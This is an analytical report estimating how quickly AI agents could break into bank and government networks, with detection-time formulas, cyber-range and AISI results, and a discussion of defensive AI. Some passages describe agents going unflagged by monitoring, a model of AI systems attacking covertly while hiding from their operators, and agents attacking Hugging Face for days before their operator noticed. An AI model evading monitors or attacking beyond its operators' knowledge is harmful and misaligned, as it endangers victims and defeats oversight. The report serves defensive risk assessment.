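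In the intrusions that Google Cloud's Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, 26 when an outsider, such as the police, told it, and five when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand.

These medians are a poor guide to how quickly a well-run bank would detect an intruder. Organisations call in Mandiant for serious intrusions, so the data would rarely include an intruder that a security operations centre removed within an hour. The data also omit undiscovered intrusions, which would raise the median if they were included.

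Mandiant has also found that criminals who break in now pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, in about 22 seconds. If a SOC leaves a minor intrusion until morning, a much more dangerous intruder may be in the system by then.

Official statistics mostly count intrusions without timing them. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337 of them. The NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that an attacker might have compromised them. Some may already have known, but the number suggests that many depend on outsiders to spot an intruder.

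AI can also make attacks faster. Gambit's investigation of the Mexican campaign, as summarised by Crisanto and colleagues, found that using AI let the attacker complete the stages of the attack in less time than organisations normally take to detect and respond to one.

### What are the chances of catching an agent?

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of the response matters. Suppose that defenders have the same chance of catching an intruder in every hour, and that they take m hours on average to detect and contain one. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes before they do is:

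P = e^(−t/m)

The defenders have about a 4% chance of catching the intruder in any given hour if m is 24 hours, and a 22% chance if m is four hours. The table applies the formula to three attack times from Zero Energy and one from Hugging Face. The last column uses an average of 16 days, which corresponds to Mandiant's median of 11 days under this formula.

| Length of attack | Average response of 4 hours | Average response of 24 hours | Average response of 16 days |
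|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 27% | 80% | 99% |
| 13 hours (upper limit for Hugging Face) | 4% | 58% | 97% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median run) | 2% | 53% | 96% |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median run) | almost 0% | 17% | 89% |

An organisation that takes as long as Mandiant's clients to notice an intruder has almost no chance of stopping any of these attacks. One that responds in a day has a roughly even chance of stopping the median run, and one that responds in four hours would nearly always stop it. As a rule of thumb, keeping the intruder's chance of success below 5% requires an average response time of no more than a third of the attack's duration, which is about five hours for the median run and less than two for the fastest.

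The formula also shows why barriers and monitoring work better together. The password changes that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested delayed the attacker by about eight hours but didn't stop the attack. If a SOC with an average response time of four hours had also been watching, that delay would have cut the attacker's chance of finishing from 35% to 5%.

The weakest assumption is that every attack can be caught. If one attack in five never sets off an alert that anybody acts on, the median run's chance of success against the four-hour SOC rises from 2% to 22%, and responding faster can't bring it below 20%.

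Real responses also take some minimum time. If a SOC takes two hours on average to detect an intruder and then always needs two more to contain it, its average response time is still four hours. But a one-hour attack would succeed every time, compared with 78% of the time under the formula. The 5.3-hour attack would succeed 19% of the time instead of 27%. The formula therefore overstates defenders' chances against very short attacks and slightly understates them against longer ones.

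The chance of detection depends on what the agent is doing and when. An agent trying hundreds of passwords is much more conspicuous than one reading files on a machine it already controls, and many organisations have fewer people watching at night. Containment may also be incomplete, because a security team that isolates one machine may not know that the agent controls others.

The formula also leaves out the time an agent might lose by trying to stay hidden, which would give the SOC longer to find it. Nobody has published a measurement of that delay.

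A 2% chance of a break-in should be more reassuring to a single bank than to a country. A criminal who attacked 100 banks, each with a 2% risk, would have an 87% chance of breaking into at least one if their defences were independent.

### Do agents set off alarms?

AISI has tested AI agents against the monitoring it uses on its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's cloud-based research platform. The copy had the same defences and detection systems as the original but held no real data. An agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to see.

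The agents found a five-step route to other users' work and data. One model found it for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably not have found it.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines themselves, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. Two organisations that both monitor their networks could therefore have very different chances of catching the same agent.

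Even the better result doesn't show that AISI would have stopped a real intruder. AISI doesn't say how soon the alerts came or how much of the route the agent had completed by then. It also ran the exercise away from the platform's everyday users. On the working platform, an analyst would have had to distinguish the agent's actions from those of real researchers, some of whom do unusual things for good reasons.

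The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also left many warning signs, and in some of the networks the AI defender reacted to signs such as repeated failed logins. The published averages combine networks with and without this defender, so they don't show how much difference it made. When antivirus software deleted a file the agent depended on, the agent could quickly regain its foothold, so deleting a flagged file isn't always enough to contain an intruder.

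Balassone and colleagues recorded a takeover of a simulated company that took 84 minutes, and an AI defender didn't prevent it. An attack that fast leaves little time to respond if somebody has to be woken up first. The company had weak passwords, so a well-run bank should hold out longer.

Neither these experiments nor Zero Energy timed a human security team against an AI agent. The table above covers only agents that outpace a security team and leaves out those that escape its notice.

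### Tests on working banks

The closest comparison comes from exercises in which professional testers attack a bank's live systems with its permission, imitating groups likely to attack that bank. Only a few of the bank's staff know about the exercise, so its security operations centre has to respond as it would to a real intruder. The Bank of England has run a scheme for these exercises, CBEST, since 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. EU law now requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo such a test at least every three years.

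TIBER-EU gives testers at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, and planning and follow-up add several months. The 12 weeks are a timetable, not a measurement of how long it takes to break into a bank, so they can't be compared directly with an agent's 15 hours. Testers work slowly to avoid being noticed, and they must not disrupt services that customers are using. If they get stuck, the few staff who know about the exercise can help them past a barrier so that they can test what lies behind it. An agent that needed only a week might still be less skilled than testers who took 12 weeks.

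Results for individual banks are confidential, but the Bank of England publishes summaries of its CBEST tests. These describe recurring weaknesses, including poor control of passwords and access rights, badly configured systems, and monitoring that misses some of what the testers do. An AI agent could benefit from all of these, and they occur at banks that supervisors watch closely. But the summaries don't report the time from entry to detection, so they can't supply the average response time that the calculation needs.

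The exercises also involve human attackers, who work slowly enough to give a SOC time to think. Supervisors have begun to adjust for this. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking supervisor, has told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed. The authority is also working with the industry on a new testing framework focused on response and recovery. In Britain, the NCSC plans to launch a scheme to check companies that carry out simulated attacks, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

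### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use AI to respond to an intrusion faster. At Hugging Face, it helped staff analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Such an analysis shows which machines and passwords an intruder touched, which staff need to know before they can be confident that the intruder is gone. The agents had already taken over Hugging Face's clusters by then, so the main benefit was probably a quicker and more reliable recovery.

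How much AI helps defenders before that point depends on which step is slow. Suppose a SOC takes 24 hours on average to respond: 16 hours before an analyst looks at the alert, two hours to investigate and six hours to isolate the machines. An AI system that examined every alert immediately would reduce the average to eight hours, and the median Zero Energy run's chance of success would fall from 53% to 15%. A system that only halved the investigation time would reduce that chance to 51%.

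The British government wants to automate more of the sequence. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents in government bodies and important companies, first to find and fix vulnerabilities and later to detect and contain intrusions. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that each organisation would keep control of the agents in its own systems. The NCSC also wants to block known malicious websites and networks automatically across the country.

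techUK describes Cyber Shield as a five-year programme, so banks and departments can't rely on the full system arriving before open-weight models catch up with the Astra models.

AI also can't make up for basic security weaknesses. Crisanto and colleagues warn that firms that have neglected the basics will become more exposed whether or not they buy AI tools. A monitoring agent can't watch a server the bank doesn't know it has, and an alert is of little use if staff can't isolate the affected machine without disconnecting half the branches.

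### Should a bank's systems shut down automatically?

Automatic responses are the fastest because they don't wait for a person. Automatically isolating an employee's laptop is an easy choice, because a false alarm interrupts one person's work for an hour or two. But a false alarm that isolated the payment system could stop wages and card payments for every customer, leave other banks waiting for money they are owed, and leave staff to sort out a queue of half-finished transfers.

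Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells security software, warns that in critical systems "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself" (Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*). He was referring mainly to industrial, medical and government systems, but the warning applies at least as well to payment systems.

If a bank's security system shut down payments automatically whenever it detected a serious intrusion, false alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Suppose the bank suffers one serious intrusion a year, and the system catches 95% of them but also shuts down payments by mistake once a month. Only about 7% of its shutdowns would be justified. The system would be worth having only if stopping an intrusion saved the bank more than about 13 times the cost of a mistaken shutdown. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could also try to trigger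 a shutdown, which would be much easier than taking control of the payment system.

Asking a person to confirm each shutdown would prevent many of these mistakes. If a manager were always available and needed ten minutes to confirm, the delay would matter little in a five-hour attack but much more against an intruder who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes. A bank could therefore isolate ordinary computers automatically and let a person decide whether to disconnect the payment system, provided that someone with that authority is always on duty.

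This division fits what supervisors are asking for. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that wider use of autonomous AI calls for human approval of high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent or return control to a person. A defensive agent with permission to disconnect servers needs these limits as much as any other agent, and would be a valuable target for an intruder.

### Isolation and recovery

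In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its benefits systems offline at 9 p.m. on the night it detected an attack, according to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*, so it apparently isolated them within hours of detecting the attack. A spokesman credited "well-rehearsed plans", London Business News' *State pension and Universal Credit portals remain offline* reports.

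A quick shutdown doesn't prove that the DWP stopped the intruder in time, because the attempt could have gone on for an hour or a month before anybody noticed.

Because of the shutdown, nobody could make a new claim the next day for Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment, two of the main benefits. Engadget reported in early December that some of the department's online services had been down for days. The department also had to promise not to penalise people who missed appointments or couldn't report a change in their circumstances because of the attack (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*).

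Regular payments continued throughout, so the department could evidently disconnect its public websites without stopping its payment systems. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of Illumio praised the quick response but said precautionary shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has moved has to disconnect everything the intruder might have reached. Illumio sells segmentation software and so has an interest in this diagnosis, but it is reasonable, because a department with better internal barriers has to switch off less.

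A bank would find it harder to disconnect its customers while keeping payments going, because many payments start with a customer using the app or a card. It can still decide in advance which services must continue and how to run them without the rest of the network. Haigh recommends this, along with testing backups and practising incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The European Central Bank also runs stress tests to check whether banks can keep providing critical services through a severe disruption, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

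Recovery also depends on how long the intruder went unnoticed. If an agent got in 11 days before anyone detected it, the previous night's backup may contain whatever the agent left behind. The bank may have to rebuild its software from a copy at least 11 days old, but it can't reset customers' balances to that date. Staff would have to check every payment since then against other banks' records, so undoing a 15-hour attack could take weeks.

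## What would a reasoned estimate for a bank or a government network look like?

Several official bodies have forecast when AI may make certain kinds of cyber attack possible, but their forecasts give years, not the hours an intrusion would take. An estimate in hours has to come from adding up the time each stage of an attack would take.

### What official bodies have said

The NCSC has given the most specific forecast. In its annual report of 3 November 2026, it judged it highly likely that Britain's critical infrastructure would suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malicious software by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. British government assessors normally use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80 to 90%. The attackers might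 use AI for a single step and take months over the rest, so the forecast is compatible with almost any break-in time.

An earlier NCSC assessment gave a "realistic possibility", which normally means slightly less than 50%, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. The two forecasts concern different events, so the higher probability in the later one doesn't measure how much the danger has grown.

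The centre's other recent judgements indicate the direction of change but don't estimate a time. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their goals. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The centre now wants organisations to review any cyber risk assessment they made in 2025 or earlier, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

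International bodies have been even less specific. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the G7 committed on 19 May 2026 to share information and map AI-related cyber risks, and that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on 22 June for faster patching and fewer exposed systems. The Financial Stability Board's August letter to G20 ministers warned about the faster patching cycle but, as Martin reported it, gave no break-in time. The European Central Bank calls frontier AI a strategic challenge for the whole bank, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

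The two papers from the Bank for International Settlements, which give their authors' views and not the institution's, also give a direction but no timeline. Aldasoro and colleagues think costs may favour attackers, and Crisanto and colleagues think banks need to do familiar things much faster. When officials do give figures in hours or days, these are usually deadlines for defenders, such as CISA's three days for the most urgent patches.

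### Systemic threat, manageable risk or old weaknesses?

Crisanto and colleagues report that few people doubt that frontier AI raises cyber risk, and that the debate since April has been about how quickly and how widely it does so. Some large financial institutions see a potential threat to the financial system as a whole. Others think their existing risk management can cope. A third group, which includes the head of the NCSC, argues that AI mainly helps attackers use old weaknesses faster.

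The threat could be systemic because banks depend on one another and on the same suppliers. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a bank has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Cheaper tools could therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same pace. AI agents are also unusually well suited to attacks, because each step produces an immediate result, such as an error message, that helps the agent choose the next one. AI may also let more people mount serious attacks. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity as medium or high risk in the first six months of its study and 56% in the second six months, although these figures cover only the users it caught.

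Defenders can answer that they get the same quick feedback when they test their own systems, with full access and no fear of discovery. Until September the field data supported them, since attackers had exploited very few of the vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI. But the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and a count of reports doesn't measure how much harm the attacks did.

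People who think existing risk management can cope point out that most defences against an AI agent are the same as those against a human intruder. Haigh accepts that none of his advice is new and that the necessary tools and standards already exist, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Financial authorities seem to agree, because Crisanto and colleagues found that they were strengthening existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

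But many organisations don't follow the existing rules. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that far too many organisations in Britain had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. Risk management also relies on forecasts, and forecasts of AI have been poor. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told the Guardian that his institute had expected Zero Energy "to remain a challenge for much longer", according to Fakti. A bank that finished its annual cyber risk review in August 2026 would have done so before OpenAI released either of the models that solved Zero Energy.

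Horne argues that incidents will rise because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, and that AI has not invented new ways to attack. The NCSC's figures support him. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: through public-facing applications, phishing, valid accounts or remote-access services. Crisanto and colleagues note an argument that finding and exploiting a vulnerability is only part of an attack, because someone still has to choose the target, keep access and avoid detection.

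But that year ended just before GPT-6 Astra came out, and both Astra models have since found routes through Zero Energy that AISI had not planted. Attackers with such a model could go beyond old weaknesses, but they would have little reason to while the old ones still work. Horne's view therefore describes recent attacks best. Even if he is right, a bank that still has those weaknesses is exposed, and the threat could be systemic, because a criminal who exploited one old flaw at hundreds of banks in a weekend could cause a crisis.

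A guest commentary for RUSI suggests that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage may come to depend on what people still add, such as rare skills or help from an insider. A bank that has fixed its old weaknesses might then have more reason to worry about a bribed employee than about an unpatched server.

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. Crisanto and colleagues mention a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count is weak evidence of exaggeration, because Anthropic was running a large project to find vulnerabilities and would have had to write about risk anyway. AISI's tests are a better check on the companies' claims, and they have repeatedly shown abilities sooner than the institute expected.

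### Counting the hours of human work

One way to estimate the length of an attack is to count the hours of skilled human work in it, then work out how quickly a group of AI agents could do the same work. A model proposed in 2023 uses this formula:

T = W / (N × V × F)

W is the number of hours of human work, N the number of agents working at once, V the speed of each agent compared with a person, and F the share of the agents' actions that go towards the attack. The formula includes F because its designer had in mind AI systems that attack without their operators' knowledge. Such a system would have to spend most of its time on its assigned work to avoid suspicion.

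The figure for W comes from the largest espionage campaigns. In the SolarWinds attack of 2019–20, hackers linked to Russia entered several US government departments through an update to widely used software. If 200 people worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks, the attack took 64,000 person-hours. The figure of 200 is a guess. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part, but their companies had been breached, which gave them a reason to make the attackers sound formidable.

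The estimates for separate stages are even rougher. In the model, studying the target and preparing the software take thousands to tens of thousands of hours, and acquiring a worldwide network of about 1,000 servers to run the attack from takes at least 10,000. The model's lower limit for the whole operation is 10,000 hours.

Those 10,000 hours would take 100 agents 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, if each agent worked five times as fast as a person and spent 1% of its actions on the attack. If the agents spent all their time on the attack, they would need 20 hours. The 20-hour figure is closer to what a criminal running the agents could expect, because they wouldn't have to hide the attack from him.

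All the inputs are dated. The 10,000 hours are for human teams from before AI could write exploits, and the size of the server network comes from a Chinese espionage group that investigators described in 2013. Both figures are also for a far bigger job than breaking into one weakly defended network, which AISI estimates takes 20 hours of expert work in the case of The Last Ones. The speed of five was a guess about models roughly a decade away. Measured speeds now range from little faster than an expert on The Last Ones to about 70 times as fast on one reverse-engineering task, so no single value of V fits a whole attack. The 1% was based on the assumption that operators would notice anything more, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days in July 2026 before their operator linked them to the attack.

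Dividing by N, the number of agents, is the least reliable step. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and 10,000 hours divided among 700 agents working at human speed gives 14 hours. The attack took just under 13 hours from the first server to control. The match could be a coincidence, because nobody knows how much human work that attack contained or how many of the 700 agents were active throughout. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy without hundreds of helpers. The networks were different, but the number of agents was a poor guide to how long the attacks took.

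Extra agents can't shorten work that has to happen in order. If 1% of the 10,000 hours consists of steps that each depend on the one before, that part takes 100 hours at human speed. The 700 agents would then need 114 hours instead of 14, and a million agents would still need 100.

### Adding up the stages

For a single network, it is better to start from the times that researchers have measured for each stage:

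T = (A + M + O) / p

A is the time to gain initial access, M is the time to move through the network, and O is the time to reach the objective once the intruder has control. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p. The formula divides by p because an attacker who repeats failed attempts one after another needs 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt takes 20 hours and succeeds 30% of the time, the average total is 67 hours.

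That total is probably too high, because the formula assumes that every failed attempt takes the full 20 hours and that the intruder then starts over. If the three stages take five, ten and five hours and each has a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 34% and the formula gives 58 hours. An intruder who kept each foothold and repeated only the failed stage would need 29 hours on average.

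The formula also assumes that another attempt might go better, which isn't true if one of the barriers is beyond the agent's ability.

Running attempts in parallel costs more but saves time. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten run at once have a 97% chance of producing at least one success within about 20 hours. The cost is uncertain but seldom prohibitive. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack using about 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, a fifth of that with several other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. AISI's estimates for comparable runs on older Claude models are more than ten times lower, possibly because developers charge much less for text that a model has already processed. At the highest of these estimates, ten attempts would cost $100,000.

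On a single network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Let a be the chance that a failure leads them to shut the attacker out for good. The chance that a persistent attacker ever succeeds is then:

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

If p is 30% and failed attempts never raise an alarm, the attacker will get in eventually. If half of the failures raise an alarm, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 46%, and if all of them do, it falls to 30%, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Running ten attempts at once also makes an early alarm more likely. If each has a 20% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one alarm is 89%. An attacker who spreads the ten attempts over ten organisations avoids most of this problem, because a failure at one seldom warns the others in time.

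### Three cases

In the table, "measured" means that somebody timed the stage on a real or simulated network like the target. "Inferred" means that the figure comes from a different kind of target or from a calculation. The table gives no number where no measurement supports one.

| Input | Small, weakly defended public body | Large bank's monitored office network | Isolated payment or classified system |
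|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 1–4 hours (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Movement inside | 1.4–21 hours (low end measured, high end inferred) | 5–43 hours (inferred) | Unknown |
| Reaching the objective | 2–6 hours (inferred) | None needed, since control of the network is the objective | Unknown |
| Chance of success per attempt | 60–100% (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Total** | **About 4 to 52 hours** | **5–43 hours after entry, if nobody intervenes** | **No estimate** |

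#### The small public body

This case could be a town council with about 20 machines, a weakness an agent can find from outside, and nobody watching for intruders. The times for initial access and for reaching the objective come from the two examples in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Anthropic doesn't identify the targets, so the figures may not apply to a council.

The low figure for movement is 84 minutes, which is how long an agent took to take over a simulated company. The high figure is how long a full token budget on The Last Ones would last at GPT-6.2 Astra's speed. The 60% success rate matches that of the newer version of Mythos Preview on that range, and the 100% rate assumes the Astra models would do as well there as they did on the harder Zero Energy.

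The low figures add up to 4.4 hours and the high figures to 31 hours, which becomes 52 after dividing by 60%. As a loose check, the best-dated part of the Mexican campaign averaged one government body every 36 hours, which falls inside the range, but the attacker broke into several victims' systems by hand, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

The range would not apply to a council with no weakness that the agent can find. The attacker would have to obtain a password or wait for a new vulnerability, and no test shows how long either would take.

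#### The bank's office network

Nobody has published a measurement of an AI agent getting into a bank from outside, so any single number would be a guess. Initial access might take minutes with a stolen password, but an attacker might find no opening for months at a bank with well-maintained systems and careful staff.

The best evidence for how long an AI would need to move through a network once inside is Zero Energy, where the fastest run took just over five hours and the slower model's median was about 43 hours. The attack on Hugging Face took between those two times. A bank's network differs from the Zero Energy cyber range in ways that could lengthen or shorten the attack, so neither figure is a firm limit.

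The Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy isn't an estimate of their chance of success against a bank or government network, because nobody was trying to stop them. Under the detection formula, a 15.4-hour attack has about a 50% chance of succeeding if the security operations center takes 24 hours on average to respond, and a 2% chance if it takes four. Both response times are assumptions, which a bank could replace with its own average from a realistic exercise. It would learn more from that than from a better measurement of the agent.

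A fast SOC lowers the chance that a break-in ever succeeds, but the successful break-ins are still short. The SOC catches the intruder in 98 of every 100 attempts and would probably then close the route that the intruder used, so the attacker can't count on 50 tries. It would therefore be wrong to divide 15.4 hours by the 2% success rate and conclude that the attack takes 770 hours, or about a month.

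#### The isolated system

No test or published intrusion shows how long an AI agent would need to get from a bank's office network to its payment systems.

If the only route to the payment system runs through the office network, the attack must take at least as long as taking over that network, perhaps five hours. If the payment also needs a second employee's real consent, a weekend could add up to 63 hours. These figures are rough inferences, and they leave out the hardest part, getting from the office network to the payment system.

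For a classified network with no outside connection, we can't calculate even a lower limit, because the time depends on somebody carrying a file onto it. This is the kind of target where RUSI's commentator expects people to matter most.

### Which input matters most?

The estimate for the small public body depends mainly on which model the attacker can use. The next table starts from mid-range values of 2.5 hours for initial access, ten hours for movement, four hours for the objective and an 80% chance of success, which together give 21 hours. It then changes one input at a time.

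| Input changed | New value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 1 to 4 hours | 19 to 23 hours |
| Movement inside | 1.4 to 21 hours | 10 to 34 hours |
| Reaching the objective | 2 to 6 hours | 18 to 23 hours |
| Success rate, frontier model | 60 to 100% | 17 to 28 hours |
| Success rate, open-weight model | 10% | 165 hours |

The 10% success rate comes from Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones. One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but an attacker limited to such a model would plausibly need a week instead of a day. That delay may not last, because Haigh expects open-weight models to catch up with the Astra models during 2027. If an open-weight model reached a 60% success rate on weak networks, the 165-hour estimate would fall to 28 hours, even if the model worked no faster.

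At a large bank, the wait for initial access could matter far more than the agent's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that an opening appears in the bank's defences once every 30 days on average. An attacker who has already chosen that bank would wait about 720 hours for one. Cutting the time inside the network from 43 hours to five would then shorten the whole attack by only 5%.

If openings appear independently, a criminal who would accept any of 100 such banks would wait about seven hours on average for the first opening. The same improvement in the agent would then cut the total time from 50 hours to 12. Banks that run the same software would tend to become vulnerable together, so the average wait would be longer than seven hours, but many banks might then be open at once.
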